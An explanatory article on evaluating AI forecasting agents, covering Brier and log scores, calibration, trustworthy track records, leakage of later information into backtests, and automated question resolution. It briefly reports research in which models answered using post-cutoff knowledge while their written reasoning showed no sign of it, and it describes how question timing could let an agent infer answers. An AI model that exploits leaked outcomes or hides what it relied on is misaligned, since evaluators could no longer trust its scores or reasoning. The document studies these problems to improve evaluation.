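# Evaluating Forecasting Agents on Resolved Questions: Accuracy, Calibration and Track Records

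## Forecasting agents, resolving questions and the Brier score

A forecasting agent is an AI system that assigns probabilities to future events. Most agents are language models with a search engine and a few other tools. For example, a user asks whether a central bank will cut its interest rate in March, and the agent looks for evidence and answers with a probability, say 35%. Once the bank has decided, anyone who recorded the forecast can compare it with the outcome. Over many questions, these comparisons form a track record, which people use to rank AI models and decide whether to trust an agent.

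Such a record is harder to interpret than an exam mark. Neither a cut nor a hold proves a 35% forecast wrong, because the forecast allows for both. An agent's forecasts can also be close to the outcomes on average even when its probabilities don't match how often events happen, and well-matched probabilities can still be far from the outcomes.

Much of the public evidence about agents comes from four places:

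- **Metaculus** is an online platform where, as Metaculus explains, people submit probabilities directly and the site combines them into a community forecast.
- **Polymarket** is a prediction market: traders buy and sell shares in an outcome, and the share price serves as a probability.
- **ForecastBench**, which Karger, Chen and colleagues introduced in *ForecastBench* (2024), puts new questions about the future to language models every two weeks and ranks the models as the answers come in.
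- **FutureEval** is Metaculus's benchmark for AI. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a leaderboard of models that all run on one fixed prompt, tournaments for bots that outside developers build, and a comparison with human forecasters, among them the hand-picked "Pros".

### From question text to probability

In early 2026 Metaculus ran a FutureEval tournament in which 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. One question was whether OpenAI would file an S-1 before 15 March 2026. An S-1 is the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission when it plans to sell shares to the public.

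Metaculus's own bots handle a question like this in one pass. AskNews, a news search service, gathers recent articles. The bot then fills a fixed prompt with the question, some background, the exact criteria for a Yes, the news summary and today's date. The prompt tells the model that it is a professional forecaster in a job interview. Before answering, the model must write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. The model ends its reply with a percentage. For the S-1 question, the status quo was no filing, so the answer would be No unless OpenAI filed before the deadline.

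Other agents do their research in a loop. In *TimeSeek* (2026), the model decides after each search whether to search again or commit to a forecast. The reference agent in *Foresight Arena* (2026) uses four tools to read a market's description, fetch its recent prices, search the news and submit its probabilities. The *TimeSeek* agents never see the market price, while the *Foresight Arena* agent can look it up and repeat it as its own forecast, which matters when judging the agents.

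How much an agent reads also appears to matter. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) allowed agents up to 100 tool calls per question. Across eight models, those that read more pages per question tended to gain more accuracy from research (a rank correlation of 0.83). Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate of the eight without tools, read less than one page per question and gained little. The sample is small, and other differences between the models may explain the correlation.

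Some designers also prescribe how the agent should reason. The agent in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) starts from a base probability, lists the factors specific to the situation and combines them under explicit rules. A natural starting point is the base rate, the share of similar past cases that turned out Yes. For the S-1 question, that might be the share of companies that filed within two months of the first serious press reports about a listing. "Base rate" can also mean the share of questions in a test that turn out Yes, so if 30 of 100 questions do, the test's base rate is 30%.

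The bot that won the early 2026 tournament, GreeneiBot2, was more elaborate. Its maker says it runs several research services in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will decide the question, and combines several runs into one forecast. Metaculus repeats this description but doesn't credit the win to any of these features. The rules in Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allow no human in the loop and require each bot to post its reasoning with its forecast. The reasoning helps readers see where a forecast came from, but it doesn't affect the score, and on a yes/no question the bot is scored only on the probability it gives.

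### How a question resolves

Resolution is the ruling on how a question turned out. For a yes/no question, the scorer records a Yes as 1 and a No as 0. The S-1 question resolved No. As Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI announced on 8 June, twelve weeks after the deadline, that it had filed confidential paperwork with the SEC.

Even a simple event such as a filing needs a definition, because a confidential filing leaves no public document to check. Polymarket ran a similar market with a deadline of 22 May. Under its rule, as reproduced by the market tracker Struct, a confidential filing counted only if OpenAI confirmed it, or credible news outlets agreed that it had happened, before the deadline. If OpenAI had filed on 20 May but no confirmation had come until June, the market would have resolved No even though the filing had met the deadline. According to ClearMarket, another tracker, this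 market uses UMA's "optimistic oracle" for arbitration, a system in which a proposed outcome stands unless somebody challenges it.

An agent can therefore understand the world well and still lose points by misreading a question's resolution criteria. Metaculus likens its criteria to a legal contract, and its administrators rule on the written text wherever they can. That text can be narrow. For example, a 2024 question asked whether OpenAI would announce plans for an IPO, a first public sale of shares, on the news section of its own website before 1 October. The question resolved No, and a leak to a newspaper would not have met the criteria.

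Some questions never resolve to Yes or No. Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and "annuls" it when one of its key assumptions fails. It does not score ambiguous or annulled questions.

Question writers can avoid much of this trouble by tying a question to a published number. Wang and colleagues asked on 1 July 2026 whether the first estimate of UK second-quarter growth would exceed the 0.6% initially published for the first quarter, and named the 13 August statistical release as the source. ForecastBench generates half of its questions from templates and public data. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives the example of whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. Such questions leave little room for dispute, but many of the events people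 most want forecast are not covered by a data series.

### The Brier score

Once a question has resolved, the scorer takes the difference between the probability and the outcome and squares it. The Brier score is the average of these squares over all questions:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $p_i$ is the probability the agent gave to a Yes on question $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. On the S-1 question, an agent that said 5% scores (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025, and an agent that said 40% scores 0.16. Squaring penalizes large errors more heavily, so a miss of 0.8 adds sixteen times as much to the score as a miss of 0.2. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes.

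A perfect score is 0, which only an agent that is certain and right every time can get. An agent that is certain and wrong every time scores 1. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, because each error is 0.5, which squares to 0.25. A baseline agent in *Foresight Arena* that draws its probabilities at random between 0 and 1 does worse, with an expected score of one third.

Bastani and colleagues reported in October 2025 that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in past forecasting tournaments, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench, while the best language model scored 0.101. A year later, the best agent that Wang and colleagues tested had a squared error about 31% lower than that of a constant 50% forecast, which gives a Brier score of about 0.17. The two tests used different questions, so the higher score doesn't mean that agents got worse.

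A score of 0.25 is easy to beat when the base rate is far from 50%. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), the original paper on the score, gives an example of ten rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who knew only the base rate would say 30% every time and score 0.21, while the actual forecasts scored 0.095. Brier reported these scores as 0.42 and 0.19 because he added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score and makes 2 the worst possible. Readers of older work should check which scale it uses.

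Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to hedge or manipulate their forecasts. By 1988, the US National Weather Service was using a slightly modified version for its rain forecasts, according to *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988). Human forecasting tournaments later applied the same kind of scoring to politics and economics. The political scientist Philip Tetlock used them to study who forecasts well, and they revealed a group of "superforecasters" who kept doing well from one set of questions to the next. Metaculus credits Tetlock's work with showing that combined forecasts could beat intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. In 2022, Zou and colleagues published a set of already resolved questions for testing language models. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues found that GPT-4, with simple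 prompting, was much less accurate than the human crowd. By October 2026, the leading agents in the study by Wang and colleagues had matched Polymarket's prices on the 54 questions where the two could be compared.

### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is how close forecasts come to outcomes, as measured by a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. It differs from the hit rate, which is the share of questions on which the forecast was on the right side of 50%. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the events to which a well-calibrated agent gives a 70% probability, about 70% happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

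An agent can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, two agents might forecast the same ten questions, five of which resolve Yes. Agent A gives every question a 50% chance of Yes. Agent B gives 80% to the five that resolve Yes and 20% to the five that resolve No.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the five events that happen | 50% | 80% |
| Forecast for the five that do not | 50% | 20% |
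| Squared error on each question | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Calibration | perfect: 50% stated, 5 of 10 happened | underconfident: all of the 80% events happened, none of the 20% events did |
| Discrimination | none | complete |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are no more informative than a coin flip. Agent B's probabilities are 20 points off in both groups, yet it is far more accurate overall. Its Brier score is less than a sixth of A's because its forecasts distinguish between the two kinds of event.

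The hit rate would leave out much of this. An agent that gave 51% to the five events that happened and 49% to the others would match B's hit rate of 100%, but its Brier score would be 0.2401, hardly better than A's.

B's miscalibration can still cost money. Wang and colleagues point out that anyone who weighs a forecast against the costs of acting on it needs the stated probability to be correct. Suppose each of the ten events would cost a firm $100 and full protection against one event costs $10, so that protection is worth buying whenever the probability exceeds 10%. A firm that follows A buys protection ten times and spends $100. A firm that follows B does the same, because even B's low forecasts are 20%. If B had said 100% and 0% instead, the firm would have bought protection five times and spent $50. At this price, B's greater accuracy is worth nothing to the firm until someone corrects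 its probabilities. A user who learns that B's 20% means "almost never" can make that correction, as Brier advised one forecaster to do after looking at 85 rain forecasts. Adjusting A's forecasts in this way wouldn't help, because A gave every event the same number.

### One forecast and a record

The agent that gave the S-1 filing 5% scored better than the one that gave it 40%, but a single question can't show which is the better forecaster. Even if the true probability was 40%, as the second agent forecast, there was a 60% chance of a No. OpenAI did file within three months of the deadline, so the second agent may have had good reason to treat a filing as a serious possibility. Calibration can't show which agent is better either, because with one event the share that happened can only be 0% or 100%.

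A single result can also make an exaggerated forecast look better than an honest one. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a forecaster who believes that an event has an 80% chance. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens, and a forecast of 99% scores 0.0001. If the belief is correct, the exaggerated forecast therefore scores better four times out of five. The rest of the time it scores 0.98, against 0.64 for the honest forecast. The honest forecaster's advantage shows only over many such questions, with an average of 0.160 against the exaggerator's 0.196.

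Ten questions are still too few to judge B's calibration. If B's probabilities were exactly right and the ten events were independent, the chance of all ten falling on the side B favoured would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. B therefore looks underconfident in the table but could be perfectly calibrated. To tell which is true, a reader needs many more resolved questions and needs to know that every forecast was recorded before its outcome was known.

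## Recording forecasts so that the record can be trusted

A live record consists of forecasts that an agent made before anyone knew the outcomes. It is the strongest evidence of the agent's skill, provided that outsiders can check how the record's keeper compiled it. Twenty good forecasts prove little if the keeper could have written some of them after the questions resolved or left out eighty bad ones.

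### What a record must contain

The table shows an example entry for the S-1 question, with invented values, and what can go wrong when an item is missing.

| Item | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast and time | 5%, 12 February 2026, 14:05 UTC | The keeper could have made or changed the forecast after the news |
| Rule for choosing questions | Every yes/no question in the tournament | The keeper could have picked the questions that went well |
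| Skipped questions | 3 of 297, after search failures | Hard questions and breakdowns disappear from the average |
| Agent's version and tools | Dated model name, prompt, search service | Nobody can tell which agent earned the score |
| Market price at that moment | 7% | Nobody can tell whether the agent knew more than the market |
| Time to resolution | 31 days | Last-minute forecasts look like long-range ones |
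| Resolution source | SEC filings and company statements, saved on 16 March | Nobody can check the ruling |

A forecast has to be recorded before the outcome becomes public, not just before the question is officially resolved. If a company files on Monday and a platform resolves the question on Thursday, an agent that answers on Wednesday can look up the outcome. For this reason, *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026), a benchmark that uses prediction-market questions, stops collecting evidence at the deadline, the start of the event or the settlement, whichever comes first.

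An outside platform's timestamp is better proof of when a forecast was made than a private log, which the keeper can edit. A keeper who wants to hide the forecasts for a while can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the forecast file. If anyone changes the file, it will no longer match the hash. But someone could still hash ten different files and later reveal only the best one, so the keeper should also announce in advance which questions count.

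The choice of questions has a large effect on the score. Tao and colleagues drop markets priced below 10% or above 90%, markets that close within 48 hours, and all but one question about each event. On the remaining questions, the market's opening prices had a Brier score of 0.215, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. An agent that also answered the near-certain questions would get a much lower (better) score without being any better at forecasting.

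Skipped questions can distort a record just as much. Suppose an agent's average squared error is 0.05 on 60 easy questions and 0.25 on 40 hard ones. Its Brier score over all 100 is 0.13, but if it skips the hard ones and the record doesn't note this, readers see only a score of 0.05. Some skips are unintentional. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, mentions a bot maker who estimated losing about 150 tournament points by missing ten questions. However skipped questions are scored, the record should at least list each one with the reason it was skipped.

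The name of the model isn't enough to identify an agent. When Tao and colleagues kept the model fixed and switched the search service, the Brier score changed by up to 0.043. Switching between four models on the same search results changed it by only 0.027.

The market price has to come from the same moment as the forecast, because prices change as news arrives. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, a critique of four papers from 2024, describes one that compared market prices from 15 April 2024 with forecasts a language model made on an unspecified later date. The model may have done well only because it had more recent news. A price from the same moment also helps readers judge whether an agent merely copied the market.

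Recording dates makes it possible to compare forecasts by time to resolution, which matters because late forecasts are often easier. In *WorldReasoner*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) gave agents evidence up to different dates. The agents answered about 62–65% of questions correctly when the forecast date fell in the first third of the period before resolution, and about 77–80% one day before resolution. In *ForecastGym*, however, the models' scores stayed roughly flat as the event approached.

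### When the model changes midway

Suppose an agent answers 200 questions with one model and scores 0.20. Its maker then installs a newer model, and the agent scores 0.15 on the next 50 questions. The score for the whole record is 0.19, which describes neither version. The lower score on the later questions doesn't prove that the new model is better, because those questions may have been easier.

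The record is best treated as belonging to the combination of model, prompt and tools that produced the forecasts. The maker can fairly present all 250 forecasts as the history of a service, but a user who wants to know how good today's agent is should look at the last 50, even though 50 questions support only a weak conclusion. Running both versions on the same questions for a few months would make the change easier to judge, but the maker would have to pay for every forecast twice.

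Changing an agent's model can greatly affect its accuracy. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the choice of model mattered more than anything else in the first four quarters of Metaculus's bot tournaments. The software around the model also matters. In autumn 2025, the five best bots beat plain versions of the same models by a margin equal to about nine months of model progress. An agent that keeps its good software but moves to a cheaper model may therefore no longer match its earlier track record.

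A track record loses some of its value even if the model never changes, because the model's knowledge of the world becomes outdated. The Metaculus synthesis warns that the scores of a bot with a fixed model drift downwards. An old record then describes the agent at a time when its background knowledge was more current.

Some forecasts depend on the work of two models. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 research their questions in October 2025. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro later that year, they gave it GPT-5's notes and told it that the date was still the day of the research. Gemini's Brier score of 0.134 therefore reflects the work of both models, and an entry that named only Gemini would omit the model that did the research.

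### Live records and backtests

A live record grows only as fast as events happen, so a developer who wants to compare two prompts this week may have to wait three months for the answers. Live tests are also hard to repeat, because the news has changed by the time anyone tries again.

In a backtest, an agent forecasts events that have already happened, while the tester tries to withhold all information from after the forecast date. The developer gets a score within hours and can rerun the test after every change. Metaculus's synthesis lists several bots that did well on live questions after their makers used strict backtests during development, although makers who never ran backtests have also stayed competitive.

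A backtest is much weaker evidence of skill because later information can reach the agent through the choice of questions, its search engine or the model's training.

### Questions that give away their own answers

Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A researcher building a backtest in 2025 can include only questions that already have answers. If the Queen had still been alive, this question would have been open, so its inclusion means the answer is No. An agent that knows when the backtest was built can therefore answer with certainty, without knowing anything about the Queen's health.

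The example comes from Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), who looked for such questions in published datasets for *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. One dataset, from Halawi and colleagues (2024), contained questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One of them was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036, which could only have resolved so early if a war had broken out. The answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset could be inferred from when they resolved. The same was true of at least 10% of the questions in PROPHET, a 2025 dataset by a different Tao and colleagues whose questions resolved by August 2024.

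These shares are large enough to affect comparisons between forecasters. If an agent would otherwise average 0.20 on every kind of question, answering 10% of the questions perfectly lowers its score to 0.18. That 0.02 difference equals the gap between superforecasters and the best language model on ForecastBench in October 2025. Paleka and colleagues showed that an agent could exploit these questions, but not that any agent had done so.

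Questions written from old news have a related flaw, because newspapers report what happened and rarely what didn't. Dai and colleagues had a language model read news articles and write questions that someone might have asked before the events. One was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have asked this in October, so a forecaster can guess from the question alone that the answer is Yes.

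To measure how much such clues reveal, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier questions and tested it on later ones, without access to news. It scored up to 80% on the four-choice questions of Dai and colleagues, where guessing would give 25%. It still scored 55% on new questions that the researchers generated with a newer model and better prompts. On yes/no questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, where guessing would give 50%, it scored only 55% and 59%.

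These datasets were built from events of 2024 and earlier, and their percentages don't apply to newer tests. Paleka and colleagues found fewer obvious leaks of this kind in ForecastBench. Testers can avoid timing leaks by keeping only questions for which they could have confirmed every possible answer by the date of the test. They would drop "Will the Queen live to be 100?", while "Will the Queen be alive at the end of 2022?" could stay. This leaves fewer questions, with shorter horizons. It is safest to write questions about the news before the events happen.

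### Searches that return later knowledge

An agent in a backtest usually searches today's web with a date filter, for example by asking Google only for pages from before the question opened. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked how well this works on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with about 100 pages for each. They found several ways for later knowledge to get past the filter:

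- A website updates a page but keeps its old date. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- An old article sits beside new links. A page from 2016 carried a snippet about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question.
- A page gives the wrong date. One page, "last updated" in 2020, mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- A page leaves something out. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran up to 2025 listed no war, so an agent could infer that none had broken out by 2024.

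Google returned at least one page with major later information for 71% of the questions, and a page that stated the answer outright for 41%. The shares for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. The researchers then selected 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned a page stating the answer, and gave an open model, gpt-oss-120b, different sets of pages. The model scored 0.242 with clean pages, about as badly as if it had always forecast 50%, and 0.108 with strongly leaking pages. The 93 questions were the worst cases, so the effect on a whole test would be smaller.

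Tao and colleagues measured the leak again in September 2026, using search services that developers commonly connect to agents. They saved search results while the questions were open, then repeated the searches with date filters for 60 questions after the outcomes were known. Gemini 3.8 Flash then made forecasts from each set of results.

| Search results | Questions whose outcome they all but state | Brier score |
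|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved before the outcome | 10% | 0.224 |
| Serper, filtered afterwards | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, filtered afterwards | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, filtered afterwards | 92% | 0.080 |

Most of the 10% in the first row comes from facts that were already public and from false alarms by the language model that judged the pages. Exa's filter did worst because it let through every undated page, and 61% of its results were undated. A stricter filter that dropped undated pages would also hide much that an agent could have read at the time.

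Even a perfect date filter wouldn't remove every leak, because the search engine ranks old pages using present-day information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently in the results. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, few people searching for Wuhan, a city of millions, would have been looking for that institute.

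*AIA Forecaster*, a technical report from late 2025 on a forecasting agent, found far less leakage. It estimates that about 1.65% of search results contained later information, and its checks found no material effect on the agent's score. Still, a low rate per result can mean a high rate per question. If an agent reads 100 results for each question and leaks fall at random, a rate of 1.65% would put at least one leak into about four in five questions. A backtest should therefore report the share of questions affected and the score with those questions excluded.

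Developers can combine several defences. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a date filter and a language model that screens the results, limits other tools to data up to the forecast date, and blocks the web pages on which the questions resolve. However, screening can make an agent look better in a backtest by removing pages that were later updated. Before the update, such a page may have contained misleading reports that a forecaster at the time would have had to deal with.

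### Models that already know the outcome

A language model's training data can also contain the outcome it is asked to forecast. Testers try to avoid this by choosing events after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its knowledge supposedly ends. But developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers become unreliable, and they don't guarantee that the training data contains no later text. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, normally responded that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it described the two leaders' meeting of 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a November visit.

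Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't work well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instructed nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. They compared scores on questions whose outcomes all nine could have seen in training with scores on questions too recent for any of them. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap. More than 98% of the models' written reasoning contained no reference to later events, so a reader who checked it would usually have found nothing wrong.

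The recent questions might have been harder. To test this, Li and colleagues looked at questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered that period, scored 0.136 on them, while GPT-5.1, whose training ended earlier, scored 0.204. On questions too recent for either model's training, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1.

A model has better background knowledge about the months around its cutoff, which can improve its forecasts even if it never saw an outcome. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none of the models could have memorized the answers. Four of them still did significantly better on the older questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 relative to the human crowd. Zhang and Stadie also proved that no number of backtest forecasts and outcomes can separate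 skill, fresh background knowledge and leaked outcomes. Comparing scores before and after the cutoff therefore can't show whether a backtest leaks.

They also worked out why a faint memory of the outcome can do so much damage. Suppose leaked information moves the honest forecast $p$ part of the way towards the outcome $y$:

$$p_{\text{leaked}} = (1-w)\,p + w\,y$$

Here $w$ runs from 0 for no leak to 1 for full knowledge of the outcome, and the leak multiplies the squared error by $(1-w)^2$. If the forecast without the leak is 40% and the event happens, the squared error is 0.36. A leak of $w = 0.5$ moves the forecast to 70% and cuts the error by three quarters, to 0.09.

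Zhang and Stadie checked their methods on a leak of known size by training two copies of a model on nearly identical documents, with outcomes stated only in one copy's documents. A single document stating the outcome improved the Brier score on its question by about 0.01, and 64 such documents improved it by 0.063. Among current models, they found a jump of 0.078 in GPT-5.5's performance at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124. They found no significant leak in five other models, but their tests could have missed leaks smaller than roughly 0.05 to 0.1.

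In principle, a tester can correct a backtest by adding the estimated leak to the Brier score. Estimating the leak requires an outside reference, such as a second model that can't have seen the outcomes and whose background knowledge goes out of date in the same way. A poorly matched reference produces false alarms. When Zhang and Stadie used the outdated GPT-3.5-Turbo as the reference for a Qwen model, they found an apparent leak of 0.055, which a better-matched reference didn't support.

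Tao and colleagues take a simpler approach for their rankings, using only questions that opened after the model's release. This leaves few questions for the newest models, and a comparison of several models can only use questions that opened after the latest release. Chi and colleagues instead removed questions that began before each model's stated cutoff. This lowered GPT-5.4's share of correct answers without search from 69.2% to 52.7%, though the remaining questions may also have been harder.

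### The "superhuman" forecaster of 2024

Several of these problems occurred together in September 2024, when the Center for AI Safety announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a backtest in which GPT-4o, with a date-limited search, forecast 177 Metaculus questions. The bot's hit rate was 87.7% and the Metaculus crowd's was 87.0%, a difference of about one question.

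The Brier scores were just as close, at 0.0999 for the bot and 0.0952 for the crowd, according to Metaculus's later synthesis. The bot moved ahead, at 0.0934, only after its makers had statistically adjusted its probabilities. FutureSearch asked whether the bot would still have won if its makers had adjusted the crowd's forecasts in the same way.

Readers soon found that later information could leak past a date limit on searches. In *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader ran a date-limited Google search for an example question from the announcement, whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. The first result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from April 2024. The bot's code checked the dates in a page's hidden tags, but this article's tags also gave 2022.

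Danny Halawi then ran the bot on a different set of questions and reported a Brier score of 0.195, against 0.141 for the crowd. Some readers wanted someone else to check his replication too. FutureSearch disclosed that it sold forecasting systems that a simple superhuman bot would make obsolete. Metaculus invited the bot's makers to enter it in a live tournament. In its 2026 synthesis, Metaculus still distrusts claims of parity with the best humans that rest on backtests, because nobody has reliably reproduced such results in large live tests.

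### Saving the evidence before the outcome

A tester can avoid most search leaks by saving the evidence while a question is still open. Every two days, Tao and colleagues used four services to search for evidence on 150 open questions, and stored each result with its source, query and time. If a collection failed, they marked it as missed and didn't try to reconstruct it. Once the questions had resolved, any model released before they opened could read the same 131,000 results offline.

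An agent limited to saved evidence can't look for more information. When models were much less accurate than the market, public information missing from their evidence accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did. Saved evidence also becomes less useful over time, because each new model may have learned the outcomes in training. A further weakness of Chi and colleagues' collection of 14,141 articles is that it relies on the articles' dates to decide what an agent may see.

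Other researchers check the forecast instead of the evidence. The method in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits an agent's reasoning into single claims, checks when each became known, and makes the agent forecast again without the claims that became known too late. This catches leaks that appear in the written reasoning, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that many leaks don't appear there.

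*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) has agents forecast events in a simulated world, so no training data can contain the outcomes. Testers can also run the world many times from the same point and estimate an event's true probability from how often it happens. It is much less certain what success in a simulation implies for real events. The main evidence so far is one case study, in which a failure seen in the simulation also appeared in forecasts of past measles cases.

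Whatever the method, a tester can announce the questions, the scoring and the checks for leaks before running the test. Wen and Gui recommend this in *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*. In their backtest of 24 past events, they hid details of the events, which they concede only partly controls leakage.

### Writing and resolving questions automatically

Live tests need a steady supply of new questions, and people write them slowly. Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch built a system that writes them with language models. An agent with web access starts from a news article or a company forecast and proposes up to seven rough questions. Another agent adds exact resolution criteria. Further agents check whether each question is worth asking, whether it is ambiguous and whether an AI system could resolve it. In autumn 2025 the system drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499. All of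 these were about events still to come, so they avoided the problem that questions written from old news can give away the outcome.

Metaculus also generates questions automatically for MiniBench, a series with short deadlines. Of the bot makers Metaculus surveyed, 54% found the series useful for testing changes quickly.

A person or model also has to resolve the questions. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) likens this task to fact-checking, since the event is over and the resolver has to find out what happened. A model that forecasts well may be bad at this, so resolvers need their own tests. Letting a model resolve questions it has forecast is also unwise, because if it misreads the criteria the same way both times, its mistake will be scored as a success.

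Bosse and colleagues had three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent resolve each question and used Claude Opus 4.5 when the copies disagreed. A human expert then checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found four errors. Two answers were wrong, and two questions should have been annulled. The researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that 3.9% of their questions needed annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus.

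In older measurements, the accuracy of automated resolution varies with the kind of question. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that GPT-4o resolved 89.3% of Polymarket questions correctly, while the answers people gave to UMA's oracle were correct 98.2% of the time. A bot built to resolve questions reached 99.3% on sports and asset prices, where it could often look up the answer in a database.

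The hardest cases for Bosse and colleagues' resolvers were obscure events that didn't happen. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents found no news of the additions and got the answer wrong, because only a search of the Treasury's database could settle it. Another question was whether a US government website would list new road-safety grants before the end of 2025. Gemini looked at the current page in January 2026, saw an update date from the right period and resolved the question. In some runs, Opus looked up archived copies of the page from that period.

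A record should therefore include a copy of the page used to resolve each question and the name of the person or model that resolved it. Wrong resolutions distort the scores of good and bad agents alike, so someone should also check a random sample by hand. Bosse and colleagues' expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, or about 22 hours for the sample of 100. Checking all 1,499 questions would have taken about 325 hours.

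## Scoring accuracy

### What the hit rate ignores

The hit rate depends only on which side of 50% a forecast is on, so a forecast of 99% always gets the same score as one of 51%. An agent that believes an event has a 51% chance can therefore report 99% without lowering its hit rate. If the belief is correct, that exaggeration would worsen its average Brier score from 0.25 to 0.48.

The hit rate is even less useful for rare events. Suppose an agent can tell borrowers with a 2% chance of defaulting from borrowers with a 40% chance. A lender would pay for that knowledge, but both probabilities are below 50%, so an agent that says 1% for every borrower gets the same hit rate. Paleka and colleagues would use the hit rate as a sanity check at most.

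### Proper scoring rules

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. The hit rate is proper but not strictly proper, because it only counts whether a forecast is on the correct side of 50%, so a forecaster who believes 51% can report 99% and expect the same score.

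The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose an event has a true probability $q$ and the agent forecasts $p$. The squared error is $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't, so the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term depends only on the event, so the agent can't change it. The term $(p-q)^2$ is zero when the agent reports $q$ and positive otherwise. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, a forecast of 90% has 0.25 and a forecast of 100% has 0.30.

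It might seem simpler to leave out the squaring and average the distances between forecasts and outcomes. The expected absolute error is

$$q(1-p) + (1-q)p = q + p(1-2q)$$

The expected absolute error is a straight line in $p$, so it is lowest at one end. The best forecast is 100% if $q$ is above 50% and 0% if $q$ is below 50%. For the event with a 70% chance, the honest forecast of 70% has an expected error of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% has an expected error of 0.30. Training or selecting agents on absolute error would therefore reward them for claiming certainty on every question.

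Even a proper score encourages honesty only if the forecaster's reward is proportional to the score. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes the York mathematics department's football prediction tournaments. MacKay was leading the first one with a few games to go, so he replaced his estimates with more cautious ones to protect his lead. Forecasters just behind the leader have an incentive to exaggerate instead and hope for luck. A bonus paid only above a threshold score has similar effects.

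### The log score and one confident miss

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper. A perfect forecast scores 0, and worse forecasts score lower. Some authors reverse the sign so that lower is better, as with the Brier score. The two scores differ most when an agent calls an event nearly impossible and it happens.

| Forecast for an event that happens | Squared error | Log score |
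|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | minus infinity |

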